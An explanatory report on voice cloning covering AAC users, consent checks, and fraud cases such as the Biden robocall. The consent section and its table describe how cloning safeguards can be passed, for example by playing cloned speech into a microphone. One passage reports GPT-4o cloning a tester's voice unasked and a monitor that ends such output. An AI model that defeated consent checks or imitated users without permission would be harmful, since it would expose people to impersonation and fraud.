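Weinberg and colleagues studied how well the available voices suit AAC users, starting with an online survey. They kept only 53 of the 692 responses, because many looked fraudulent or came from people who gave no proof that they used AAC. The 53 respondents were moderately satisfied with their voices, at 3.4 out of 5 on average. Three quarters thought it important that a voice reflect their cultural identity. Personalising a voice got the worst rating, 2.7, and 57% rated it difficult.

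Satisfaction was lower among non-binary respondents (2.6, compared with 3.6 for men and women) and among people born outside the United States (2.7, compared with 3.6 for those born there). There were only eight people in the first group and ten in the second, so the size of the gaps is uncertain, but respondents' comments support them. Spanish speakers could find voices from Spain but none from Argentina or Mexico. One non-binary respondent used a child's voice as the closest option to a neutral one.

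Cloning did not always help. An Australian respondent struggled to complete the recordings for Apple's Personal Voice and thought the result sounded very American. The voice made them "viscerally uncomfortable", and they never used it. A respondent who had had a stroke was happier with a simpler method, which was to work with a speech therapist to adjust the pitch and tone of a voice until it matched recordings from before the stroke. They called the process "emotional but worth it".

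The researchers then interviewed six AAC users and asked each to describe an ideal voice. They also built a tool that asked ten questions about the person's culture, region and way of speaking and turned the answers into a second description. ElevenLabs generated three candidate voices from each description. The participants chose one from each set and rated how much it felt like a version of their own voice. The average rating was 3.3 for voices based on their own descriptions and 3.5 for those based on the tool's, though individual ratings varied widely.

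The process worked very well for one man. He is Black, had used AAC since childhood, and thought his device sounded like "a white man and a robot". The voice he picked reminded him of his late stepfather. Another participant asked for a gender-neutral voice that could switch between English and Mandarin, but the software kept producing gendered voices and gave the English an unrequested Chinese accent.

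A third participant, from Argentina, had spoken for years through a Mexican Spanish voice called Rodrigo and had made a career in radio with it. During the interview he sent samples of the new Argentine voices to friends, who knew him by the Rodrigo voice, and they replied that it wasn't him. A new voice, even a clone made from old recordings, may therefore sound wrong to the people closest to the user, however well it matches how the user once spoke or would have spoken.

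### When the provider updates its model

Tobias Weinberg, the lead author, lost the ability to speak at 15, in Argentina, and has used AAC for more than 13 years. For the past year he has given talks in an Argentine voice that he designed by writing and refining descriptions for ElevenLabs. He was unexpectedly happy when he first heard it, after a decade of voices that sounded nothing like him. Then ElevenLabs updated its model, and the voice changed. Its accent sometimes shifted mid-sentence, and the same text could come out differently each time.

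Weinberg's voice was generated, not cloned, but a clone that runs on a company's servers carries the same risk. A model has to fill in what a short recording leaves out, and a new model may do so differently, so an update can change the voice even when the recording stays the same. This would be a nuisance for most customers, but people who speak through a clone would sound different to everyone they know, without having any say in it.

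One way to stop a cloned voice from changing is to keep a fixed copy of the model. Dange and colleagues did this for research, running one version of IndicF5 on a hospital computer without any outside service. A patient with such a copy would keep the same voice for as long as the computer worked, but would miss later improvements unless they chose to switch. Companies could offer the same choice by keeping old versions available.

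### Choosing a tone in time

One respondent to the survey by Weinberg and colleagues complained that they could not sound sarcastic. Colin Portnuff, the engineer with motor neurone disease, made the same complaint in 2006, and said he had got into trouble for remarks that people would have excused if his tone had been milder.

*17 Ways to Say Yes* (Pullin and Hennig, 2015) describes an exercise to find out which tones people want. At a conference in 2008, 40 people familiar with AAC each listed the ways they would choose to say "yes" if they could have only 17. The lists contained 257 different descriptions. Some named an emotion, such as "angrily". Many others, such as "patronizingly" and "pleadingly", described the relationship between the speakers, and the rest described what the speaker was trying to achieve or how the voice sounded. Emotions made up less than half of the answers however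 the researchers sorted them, and by some counts less than a tenth of the different descriptions.

The emotion controls in many current cloning systems offer Ekman's six emotions or something close to them. A user can ask for a happy or a sad "yes", but neither conveys "go on, I'm listening". Users can name such tones in written instructions, but people may not agree on what the names mean. In a later exercise, one person who had a deadpan delivery in mind built sarcasm out of "bored" and "emphasizing", while another who imagined an exaggerated delivery used "loudly", "energetic" and "emphasizing".

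Choosing a tone also takes time. At 8 to 20 words a minute, typing a two-word instruction such as "slightly sarcastic" takes 6 to 15 seconds. Selecting a button is much faster. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user selects a button by looking at it for half a second to a second. Even with the time needed to find the right button, this adds little to a sentence that took 30 seconds to type. The delay matters more for a one-word answer, because a cheerful "yes" that comes two seconds late may sound reluctant.

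Pullin and Hennig propose that users prepare tones of voice in advance, so that they only have to pick one during a conversation. In their design concept, Speech Hedge, the user builds each tone in private by combining up to eight of 16 basic qualities, such as "politely" or "questioning". The user then arranges the finished tones in sets of 16 for particular occasions, such as a party or a formal meeting. Speech Hedge predates current cloning, but the idea would suit today's systems. Since a clone copies the mood of its reference recording, a person banking their voice could record the same passage in several moods and later assign each mood to a button.

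Software could also choose the tone. Frisch and colleagues suggest that a device could learn which tone a user normally picks for a phrase and offer it automatically, or infer one from what the other person has just said. This would be faster, but it could give users a tone they did not intend. Some might accept that risk. Weinberg and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AAC users gave up some control over their wording to get a joke in on time.

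Judging by typing and selection speeds, an eye-tracker user can probably choose a tone in time for a full sentence if it takes one button, but probably not for a quick reply. Frisch and colleagues treat tone controls for AAC as still needing tests, first of one control at a time and then through diaries that users keep over a longer period.

### Use at home

Diaries would fill a large gap, because the research on clones for people without speech consists mostly of first impressions. Dange and colleagues collected ratings straight after playback and used none of the standard questionnaires on communication or quality of life. Weinberg and colleagues also relied on ratings from a single session, which they acknowledge is a weakness. They mention users who banked their voices and found the result uncanny, recognisably theirs but wrong in ways they couldn't explain. Over time, someone can grow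 into a voice, as the Argentine man grew into Rodrigo, or start to find a voice wrong that seemed right at first.

The benefit of a clone probably also depends on what the person uses the device for. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* cites a survey of carers, who reported that people with the disease used AAC most for expressing basic needs. A stock voice is adequate for that, but 80% of the carers also considered it essential or desirable that a device help the person stay connected with others. A familiar voice should matter most in talk with family and friends. Speed also matters there, and a clone cannot improve it.

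The most useful study would give people both a clone and a good stock voice on the same device for several months, and record which one they chose, with whom, and how the conversations went. Without that comparison, researchers cannot tell how much of a user's satisfaction comes from hearing their own voice and how much from having a modern, natural-sounding one. Barry's case is ambiguous in the same way, because a fluent stock voice might have held the minister's attention just as well, though it would not have given Barry the feeling of hearing himself again.

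### Brain implants that speak in a former voice

The longest detailed record of daily use comes from a man who does not type at all. Casey Harrell has motor neurone disease and can no longer speak intelligibly or use his hands. In 2023, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes the first results, in which software decoded the words he was trying to say and read them out in a voice designed to sound like his own before the disease. Card and colleagues followed his use of an improved system at home:

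1. Harrell tries to speak, or silently mouths the words, and the electrodes record the activity of his brain.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which phoneme he is attempting.
3. Language models turn the phonemes into words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and the words appear on a screen.
4. At the end of the sentence he can correct it, and he can have the synthetic voice read it aloud.

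He used the system for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years with no researcher present, and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. He had managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse. By his own strict ratings, the system got 53% of the sentences exactly right and 26% mostly right. He corrected another 13%, and the remaining 8% or so were wrong.

In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, by Harrell and Card, Harrell describes how this has changed his life at home. Previously, an assistant had to interpret a small part of what he wanted to say, in a nearly silent room. Now he reads to his seven-year-old daughter, helps with problems at school and plays word games with the family. "Now I am part of the conversation," he writes. He has also kept working.

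This is much stronger evidence of everyday benefit than any rating of a sample, but most of it concerns the implant, and the cloned voice is an optional last step. The figures for hours, speed and accuracy do not measure what the clone adds, since a ninefold increase in speed would have changed Harrell's life with a stock voice too.

After Harrell finishes a sentence, the newer version of the software still typically needs 1.8 seconds to settle the wording, and about five seconds if the sentence has 20 words or more. In answers published with *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he remarks that very short sentences are less reliable because the software has little context to work from. Quick replies are therefore a weak point here too. The voice is also generated from text, which contains none of the emphasis or melody that Harrell intended.

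Other researchers have removed the text stage. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes an implant, tested in a man with ALS, that turns brain activity directly into sound. It does so in less than a hundredth of a second, according to *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, and picks up the intended pace and prosody along with the speech sounds. Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* reports that the man could raise his pitch for a question, stress a chosen word and sing. Because the tone comes from the attempt to speak, a user of such a system would not have to choose one from a menu.

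Hearing the voice immediately seems to matter to the speaker as well as the listener. Ellery, writing for the University of California, describes a participant, Ann, who tried two systems. The older one first decoded her words as text, while the newer one produced speech almost as she attempted it. Ann felt more in control with the newer one, and one of the researchers said that hearing her own voice in near-real time increased her sense of embodiment.

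These results come from very few people, as does much of the evidence on brain implants of this kind. Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026) caution in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* that such evidence should be taken as proof that the method can work, not as a measure of how well it would work for others. Harrell's system connects to his head by cables, takes his carers about 20 minutes to set up each day and is too bulky to use away from home. He most wants it to be portable, wireless and able to go straight from brain to voice.

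## What must consent to a voice clone cover, and how can it be checked?

People who agree to a recording usually know what it will contain. A clone can speak any text for as long as somebody keeps it, so permission to record a voice doesn't settle what the clone may say or how long it may be used.

### What the speaker agrees to

In August 2024 two professional audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs in federal court in Delaware. They alleged that the company had cloned their voices without consent or payment and was letting customers use the clones, called "Bella" and "Adam", for free (Pappas, 2024, *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices*).

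Suppose that a narrator agrees to read one novel for a publisher, which may then sell the reading. Several questions remain:

- May anyone make a clone? An audiobook contains hours of clean speech, so nobody would need to ask the narrator for anything more.
- What may the clone say? Correcting a misread line in the novel is close to the original job. Reading the sequel takes away the narrator's next job, and an advertisement lends the narrator's voice to a product.
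- Who may operate it? The text could come from the publisher's editor, from a company that later buys the publisher, or from any customer of a cloning service.
- Where will the recording and the clone be, and for how long? Anyone who gets hold of the recording can make another clone from it.
- May a company train other models on the recording? The narrator's speech would then help to produce competing synthetic narrators.
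- Can the narrator withdraw, and what has to stop if so?
- What happens when the narrator dies?

Dange and colleagues cloned the voices of tongue cancer patients before surgery, with written consent that specifically covered the recording, the cloning, and the use of the clone's speech for research and clinical communication. The audio never left the hospital's own systems. Patients who signed agreed to using the clone to talk to nurses, but not necessarily to a daughter later using it to record a message for the grandchildren. Some patients with advanced cancer might want to decide that themselves.

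Providers don't always let speakers limit how their voice clones are used. ElevenLabs runs a public library where people can share clones of their own voices with other customers. In an undated FAQ hosted by Voice123, a marketplace for voice actors, ElevenLabs said it had no way to stop particular brands from using an actor's voice or to exclude types of content such as advertisements.

The effect of withdrawing consent depends on how the clone works. A zero-shot system needs only the reference recording or a speaker embedding, so deleting every stored copy of both ends the clone on that system. A fine-tuned clone has its own parameters, which the company must also delete. If the company has also trained its general model on the recording, the only sure way to remove the speaker's contribution is to train the model again without that recording. None of these steps removes audio that customers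 have already generated and saved.

A company that runs a clone on its own servers can switch it off for every customer at once. For example, OpenAI may return an error when a developer requests a deleted or revoked voice. But nobody can switch off a clone that a stranger makes with a downloaded open model and a clip of the speaker.

### Ticked boxes and fixed statements

In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports published a test of cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning, according to Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*

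IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) describes a Consumer Reports test of voice cloning services that used existing audio of one of its employees. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required the testers to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration. Descript required them to record a consent statement, but Consumer Reports found this easy to get round. Resemble AI's safeguards were also better than a ticked box, but not reliable.

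A ticked box shows only that a customer claimed to have permission. It may help to hold a customer who lied responsible later, but the speaker has no part in the check and may never learn of the clone.

Microsoft and OpenAI require the speaker to record a statement with fixed wording. For Microsoft's personal voice feature, speakers give their name and say they are aware that a company, which they also name, will use recordings of them "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice". For OpenAI, speakers declare that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it "to create a synthetic voice model".

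Microsoft's speakers say only that they are "aware" of the plan, which is weaker than agreeing to it, but their statement names the company that will operate the voice. OpenAI's speakers consent outright, but their statement names only OpenAI, although the voice will usually speak for one of OpenAI's customers. Neither statement mentions what the clone may say, how long anyone may keep it or how to withdraw consent. A contract can cover these points, but someone who checks only the recording will not know whether one exists.

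OpenAI also compares the statement with the sample it clones. It rejects the request if the voices don't match or if the speaker departs from the script. Only approved customers can clone from recordings, and each organisation can make at most 20 such voices. The script is available in 16 languages, including Hindi but not Kannada, which most of Dange and colleagues' patients spoke.

Both companies accept the statement as an audio file, and anyone can look up the words, so an impostor with a clip of the victim could use another cloning program to generate it. Comparing the voices might not expose this, because clones from some systems score as more similar to the reference recording than other real clips of the same person do. A similarity threshold low enough to accept most honest speakers would probably accept most of those clones too. Companies can add software that looks for signs of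 synthetic speech, and OpenAI's restriction to approved customers should keep out many casual impostors.

### A new sentence, spoken live

Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) lists unique spoken consent statements among Consumer Reports' recommendations. A sentence that nobody has seen before cannot be in an old recording. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from the company behind a large platform for sharing AI models, describes a working example called a voice consent gate:

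1. A language model writes two new sentences. In one, the speaker gives consent and names the cloning model. The other concerns an everyday topic, such as the weather, and adds a variety of speech sounds.
2. The speaker reads both aloud. Hugging Face recommends taking the sound directly from a microphone and refusing uploaded files.
3. A speech recogniser checks the words against the text.
4. If they match, the cloning model uses this same recording as its reference.

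The last step prevents anyone from combining one person's consent with another person's voice, because an impostor who reads the sentences gets a clone of their own voice. Hugging Face acknowledges that an impostor could still have a different cloning program speak the new sentences and play the result into the microphone.

The gate also limits the quality of the clone, because the reference recording is only about eight seconds of careful reading. Hugging Face suggests a variant in which the speaker reads a reworded sentence consenting to the use of other recordings. The software then has to check that the consent recording and the other recordings are of the same person, as OpenAI's does.

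Two of the companies that relied on ticked boxes in 2025 now describe live checks. Until 23 September 2026, developers using Speechify's cloning service could send the speaker's name and email address as evidence of consent, according to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. The speaker now reads out a phrase that Speechify issues. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* says the company compares the recording with both the phrase and the voice to be cloned, then keeps it as a record.

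ElevenLabs' guide to voice cloning describes a spoken check for both its instant clones, which are zero-shot, and its professional clones, for which it fine-tunes a model. According to the guide, the check shows that the customer was present and took part, but it can't guarantee that the recording is of that customer. ElevenLabs leaves whoever makes the clone responsible for having permission.

ElevenLabs doesn't let customers make a professional clone of another person's voice, even if that person agrees, according to its *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* The speaker has to make and verify the clone in their own account, and can then share it privately through a link. Because the speaker controls the account from the start, it should be easier for them to see who has the voice and to take it back.

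Apple's Personal Voice gives the speaker even more control. According to Apple, the user reads 10 randomised phrases, or three-word phrases if full sentences are difficult. The voice is created on the user's device, and other apps can speak with it only with the user's permission. To use the voice on several devices, the user can store an encrypted copy in iCloud. Apple advises developers to use such voices mainly in AAC apps, according to WWDC Notes' summary *Extend speech synthesis with personal and custom voices*. These rules cover how the voice is stored and operated better than a spoken consent sentence does. But a relative could still persuade someone to read the 10 phrases without explaining what they were for.

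Live checks also turn away some honest people. ElevenLabs advises customers who keep failing to speak in a style similar to their uploaded audio and wait 24 hours before trying again (*What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice Clone (PVC)?*). Matching the style makes sense because speaker encoders make more errors when the emotion differs between two clips. An actor who uploads dramatic scenes and then reads a line flatly is therefore more likely to fail.

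### What a human reviewer adds

ElevenLabs' support staff can look into failed checks and let the customer start again. According to ElevenLabs' *Can I share an AI-generated voice in the Voice Library?*, only professional clones "verified by a human" may go into its public library. A reviewer can notice that an account in a student's name is offering the voice of a well-known newsreader, which no similarity score would reveal. Listening alone is much less useful, because strangers usually think a clone and its original are the same person.

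| Check | What it shows | How someone could pass it without the speaker's informed consent |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | A customer claimed to have permission | Tick the box |
| Fixed statement in an uploaded file, matched to the sample | The statement and the sample are in similar voices | Have another cloning program speak the statement |
| New sentence spoken live and matched to the sample | Someone produced that sentence in a similar voice during the check | Play cloned speech into the microphone, or pressure the speaker |
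| Human review | A person found the request plausible | Submit forged documents or a convincing story |

Requiring a live sentence is clearly the best automatic check, because it rules out old recordings and makes the impostor do more work. It is uncertain how much misuse this prevents in practice. The companies' pages describe what the checks are meant to do, whereas Consumer Reports tried to defeat them. ElevenLabs and Speechify have changed their stated rules since that test, so someone would have to repeat it.

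### Control of a voice that someone speaks through

For people who depend on a synthetic voice, consent has to place obligations on the company as well as give it permissions. In a small example from Preece and colleagues, Jamie Preece's device used to suggest "Emma", his partner's name, when he typed "I love you", but a software update reset the predictions without warning. The company told him that the new version would soon catch up, but it hasn't. Preece objects that parts of his voice can disappear without his having any say.

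Stephen Hawking kept his old synthetic voice after companies stopped supporting it on new equipment. He commissioned a version that would run on that equipment, with help from Intel and the engineers around him in Cambridge. Preece and colleagues conclude that owning a voice includes being able to keep it after its maker stops supporting it. Few users have Hawking's resources. According to ElevenLabs' help pages, customers can't export their clones or use them anywhere else, so anyone who speaks through one needs an agreement that guarantees notice of changes and some way to keep using the old version.

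Consent should also cover who else can choose the words. For 36 years Preece relied on other people to interpret his speech, and they sometimes softened it, so an insult might come out as "Jamie doesn't like him". He now has several pages of swearing on his device and takes them seriously. But he also counts Emma's speaking for him as part of his AAC, because she can convey an idea in a meeting faster than the device can. A rule that only the owner may operate a voice would therefore be too strict for him. He needs to choose who helps and to be able to correct them.

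### When the speaker cannot give or renew consent

Sarah Ezekiel, whose family found eight seconds of her voice on an old tape, could not have read out a sentence for any of these checks. OpenAI requires a spoken statement, and its rules make no obvious exception for someone in her position. People with badly slurred speech might also fail, because the speech recogniser gets their words wrong or because their voices no longer match recordings from before the illness.

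An exception to the spoken consent statement seems right for people who can no longer speak, provided that it requires different evidence. They can still agree in writing or through a communication device, and they have more to gain from a clone than anyone else. However, an impostor with an old recording could claim to be in the same position. A spoken statement is meant to show both that a person agrees and that the voice is theirs, so without one a company has to establish these facts separately. The person could answer questions through their device on a video call, a clinician could confirm the diagnosis, and relatives could confirm whose voice is on the recording. Tessl's *PVC Verification*, a guide for software developers, describes how to request manual verification from ElevenLabs with supporting documents, so the means for such an exception exist.

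A volunteer who donates recordings for someone else's synthetic voice, as VocaliD's volunteers did, might reasonably want to forbid obscenity or political statements in a voice that friends could recognise. But the recipient's voice would then have someone else's limits built in, much like the early devices that, according to Preece and colleagues, spoke euphemisms when users typed swear words. The recipient's freedom should come first, because this is their everyday speech. Volunteers who dislike that can decline, so long as someone tells them plainly beforehand that the recipient will be able to say anything.

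The same reasoning limits withdrawal. A donor who withdraws takes away the recipient's way of speaking, whereas a publisher loses only money when a narrator withdraws from its clone. Preece and colleagues suggest permanent permissions for the technology behind AAC, so that nobody can take it back from people who have come to rely on it. Donors could similarly be free to withdraw only until a recipient starts using the voice. This is a big commitment for a donor, who may come to regret it for good reasons. Blending the donor's voice with the recipient's own sounds, as VocaliD did, makes the commitment easier to accept because the result is less recognisable.

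A parent's consent can reasonably cover a voice clone that a child needs for speaking, but not one for advertising or entertainment. A general ban on cloning children's voices would harm children who need AAC to speak. VocaliD's founder, Rupal Patel, once saw a little girl and a grown man talking to each other through devices that had the same voice. Still, a child can't foresee what it will mean to have a copy of their voice exist when they are 30, which is a reason to forbid cloning. OpenAI bars children's voices from its tool for generating voices from written descriptions. If a child's voice is cloned, the child should be able to replace or delete the clone later.

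Parents' and children's wishes can also conflict. Preece and colleagues know a young person whose family is resisting her wish for a new synthetic voice, and wonder whether she might phase it in gradually, perhaps without telling anyone. Her family has a real interest in a voice they have grown used to, but she has to speak with it, so her preference should normally win.

Someone who expects to lose mental capacity, for example through dementia, can record their voice and leave instructions while they can still decide. Following those instructions respects the person's considered choice and may preserve a familiar way to communicate. But once the person can no longer object, a helper may type what they "would have said". Preece's helpers altered his words even though he knew exactly what he meant. The instructions should therefore name who may operate the clone and exclude serious matters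 such as money and medical consent. If the voice distresses the person, that should count against using it, whatever they agreed to earlier.

A family may find comfort in hearing a dead relative's voice again, though existing recordings already offer some of that. A clone adds words that the person never chose and can't object to, such as forgiveness for a son or approval of a second marriage, and relatives may disagree about whether the person would have said them. If the person left clear wishes, those should decide the matter. Otherwise, a banked voice is weak evidence of consent, because people usually bank their voices to use while they are alive. Playing messages that the person composed before death is much easier to justify than generating new ones. A family couldn't clone a dead relative's voice through a provider that requires a live check, but could still use an open model at home.

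### Words that a language model proposes

Cloned voices increasingly speak words that software has written, from predictive text to whole sentences offered by a language model. One argument against separate approval is that some AAC users will give up control over their wording to reply in time. Preece's words can be his own without being spontaneous, since he stores whole comedy routines on his device and plays them line by line with a foot pedal.

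But he wrote those routines. Listeners naturally take words in someone's voice as that person's own view. In one questionnaire item, Dange and colleagues ask whether the respondent would trust the clone to communicate "the patient's words". If the software speaks a sentence before the user has seen it, the words may not be the patient's.

Approval need not take long, because reading and selecting a suggested sentence is much faster than typing one, and selecting it can count as approval. Checking a sentence before it is spoken is worthwhile because the system may get it wrong. Casey Harrell's brain implant, for example, got only about half of his sentences exactly right. A user could still give standing permission for harmless automatic phrases such as "I'm typing".

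OpenAI offers cloned voices for conversational assistants, in which a language model writes each reply while the customer waits. No person approves the words, and the voice actor may never hear them. The consent statement the actor reads aloud mentions only the creation of a voice model. An actor who is happy to have a clone read a company's fixed announcements has not also agreed to have it speak replies written by a language model, so the agreement should include separate consent for that use.

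## What harm is done with voices cloned without consent?

Cloning a voice without permission can harm the listener who believes the clone and the person whose voice is copied. It can also make the public less sure which recordings to trust. Fraud is the easiest of these harms to count, because victims report how much they lost. But the main American statistics don't separate cloned voices from other kinds of deception, so the large totals in news stories about voice cloning mostly measure losses from those other kinds.

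### Relatives, bosses and bank customers

In a distress scam, a caller who sounds like a grandchild, or another relative or friend, claims to need money urgently. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses victims reported from these scams at just over $5 million. It is unclear from the wording whether that includes all distress scams or only those in which the victim suspected AI. Either way, it is a tiny part of the $20.9 billion in reported losses to internet crime in 2025.

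Companies can lose much more in a single case. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks an employee to send a payment. The request usually comes by email, but a call in the boss's voice can back it up. In an early example from 2019, criminals used a voice this way to steal $243,000 from a British energy company.

A much larger theft took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. A finance employee of the British engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of them fakes, and then sent the fraudsters 200 million Hong Kong dollars (about US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee had doubted the original message but set those doubts aside after seeing and hearing familiar people. The fake faces may have mattered as much as the voices, but the imitation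 overcame a suspicion that might have stopped an ordinary email fraud.

In 2025 the FBI began recording whether complaints mentioned AI, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. The table shows some of the crimes that could involve a cloned voice.

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | All losses | Losses in AI complaints | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
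| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud, including distress scams | 23,159 | 626 | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
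| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The $893 million in AI-related losses covers chatbots that write messages, fake profiles and fake videos as well as cloned voices, and the FBI gives no separate figure for voices. Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the total. The FBI describes swindlers who use chatbots to keep up thousands of conversations at once, and others who fake celebrity endorsements. Some of those endorsements use cloned voices.

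The figures also miss many cases, because victims mention AI only if they suspect it. The FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved. A grandmother who gets a distress call can't tell whether she heard a clone or a young man crying. If she has read about cloning, she may also blame AI for a convincing human impersonator. And many people never complain to anyone. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, Greisman, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, called reported losses a fraction of the real ones.

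People aged 60 and over lost the most. They made 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but suffered 39% of the losses, about $352 million.

The FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. Its headline figures don't separate scams that used cloned voices from other kinds of impersonation. Reports of people posing as government officials rose by 40%, partly because of a wave of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice.

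Some banks let customers identify themselves by speaking. Their software accepts a caller whose voice is similar enough to a stored speaker embedding. A threshold loose enough to admit a customer with a cold will probably admit a good clone too, unless the bank also checks for synthetic speech. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at Lloyds Bank with a clone of his voice, though he also had to give his date of birth.

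Criminals can get into an account more easily by deceiving its owner. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $360 million. Its alert on the subject concerns criminals who pose as a bank's support staff. The customer has never met the supposed employee, so the criminals can use any pleasant voice.

### The person whose voice it is

People whose voices are cloned often lose no money and may find out only after others do. In 2024 the YouTuber Jeff Geerling noticed that the electronics manufacturer Elecrow had cloned his voice without asking. The company apologised and removed the material. The dispute probably ended quickly because Elecrow was easy to identify and had a reputation to protect.

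The harm from a fake recording is harder to undo when its maker is anonymous. In October 2023, as the British Labour Party's conference began, someone released a fake recording in which the party's leader, Keir Starmer, seemed to verbally abuse his staff. Because the recording was anonymous, Starmer had no company to ask for an apology.

Financial loss is a poor measure of the harm done by harassment with cloned voices. The FBI received 763 complaints of harassment or stalking that mentioned AI, with reported losses of only $1.4 million, or about $1,900 per complaint. Someone who hears a clone of their voice say something vile may have no financial loss to report. The complaints also include fake images and text, so the number involving voices is unknown.

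A voice assistant can imitate its user without being asked. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT's voice conversations, had occasionally done this during testing. In one example, the model suddenly exclaimed "No!" and continued in a voice like the tester's.

GPT-4o takes in and produces sound directly, so the user's speech is part of the sequence that the model continues. This helps explain how it can clone the user's voice unintentionally, since VALL-E clones a voice in much the same way, by continuing a recording. OpenAI limited the assistant to a few approved voices and added a second program that ends the conversation if the output deviates from them. In the company's own tests, this program caught every significant deviation. OpenAI did not report that the fault had harmed anyone, but a consent check on a cloning product does not protect against a general-purpose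 model that can clone voices as a side effect.

### The robocall in President Biden's voice

The best-documented misuse of a cloned voice came just before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, asked a New Orleans magician to make a recorded phone message in President Biden's voice. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, Kramer emailed the script at 8:57 on the Saturday morning before the primary, and the magician sent back two versions of the audio at 10:13. The magician used ElevenLabs software, and Kramer's father paid him $150.

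The voice used one of Biden's favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told people to "save your vote for the November election". This was misleading, because people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. On the Sunday evening, a calling company placed 9,581 calls to people likely to vote Democratic. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was working on a campaign to get voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. Barrington and colleagues put the number of calls in the tens of thousands, but the figure of 9,581 comes from the company that carried them.

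Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay a $1 million penalty. The next month, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, and it treated the cloned voice as further evidence that he meant to deceive.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on 11 felony charges of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 on 13 June 2025. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Kramer's lawyers called the primary a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not approved it, and argued that the voter suppression law therefore did not apply. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate there.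 Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

But Kramer lost a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters, which helps citizens register and vote, and three people who had received the call. Two of the calling companies settled, and acknowledged in a judgment (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) that the call had the potential to intimidate voters. Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge accepted the allegations against him as true without testing them at a trial.

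The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) sets out the damages. Each voter was entitled to $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under the state's election laws, and the court could triple the total because Kramer had acted knowingly:

($500 + $2,000) × 3 = $7,500

The acquittal did not affect the civil claims, because they relied on different laws and required less proof. On 21 November 2025 the court ordered Kramer to pay the three voters $22,500. The court also permanently barred him from sending deceptive political robocalls made with AI, according to the League of Women Voters. The Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer told a reporter he would pay neither the $22,500 nor the FCC's $6 million.

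Biden received nothing from these proceedings. The damages went to people who had answered the phone, and the criminal charges that dealt most directly with impersonation failed. The law made it easier to punish Kramer for how he delivered the message than for using Biden's voice.

The call's effect on the election is doubtful. All three voters in the civil case realised that the call was fake and voted anyway, and Biden won the primary on write-in votes. But these three are not a fair sample, since people who stayed at home because of the call would have been less likely to join a lawsuit. The League had to divert staff and money to tell voters that the message was false. A less visible harm is that people come to doubt genuine recordings, as listeners did in Lavan and colleagues' study when they heard real voices alongside good clones.

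### Are three seconds of speech enough?

Warnings about distress scams often say that a criminal needs only three seconds of a person's speech. The figure seems to come from VALL-E, a system that Microsoft presented in January 2023 as able to imitate a new speaker from a three-second recording. Later that year McAfee, which sells security software, spread the claim more widely by announcing that three seconds could produce an 85% match, though a similarity score means little on its own.

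With three seconds of recorded speech, a current system can score well on software tests of likeness, though a longer recording usually gives a closer match. Those scores don't show whether a person would believe the voice. In Barrington and colleagues' study, the clones that convinced most listeners were each made from two short recordings. Clips in the study averaged 5.4 seconds, so the two together probably lasted around ten. The listeners didn't know the speakers, whereas a distress call has to convince a parent or grandparent. The study did not test whether three seconds are enough for that. The Biden call doesn't answer the question either, because hours of clean recordings of a president are easy to find.

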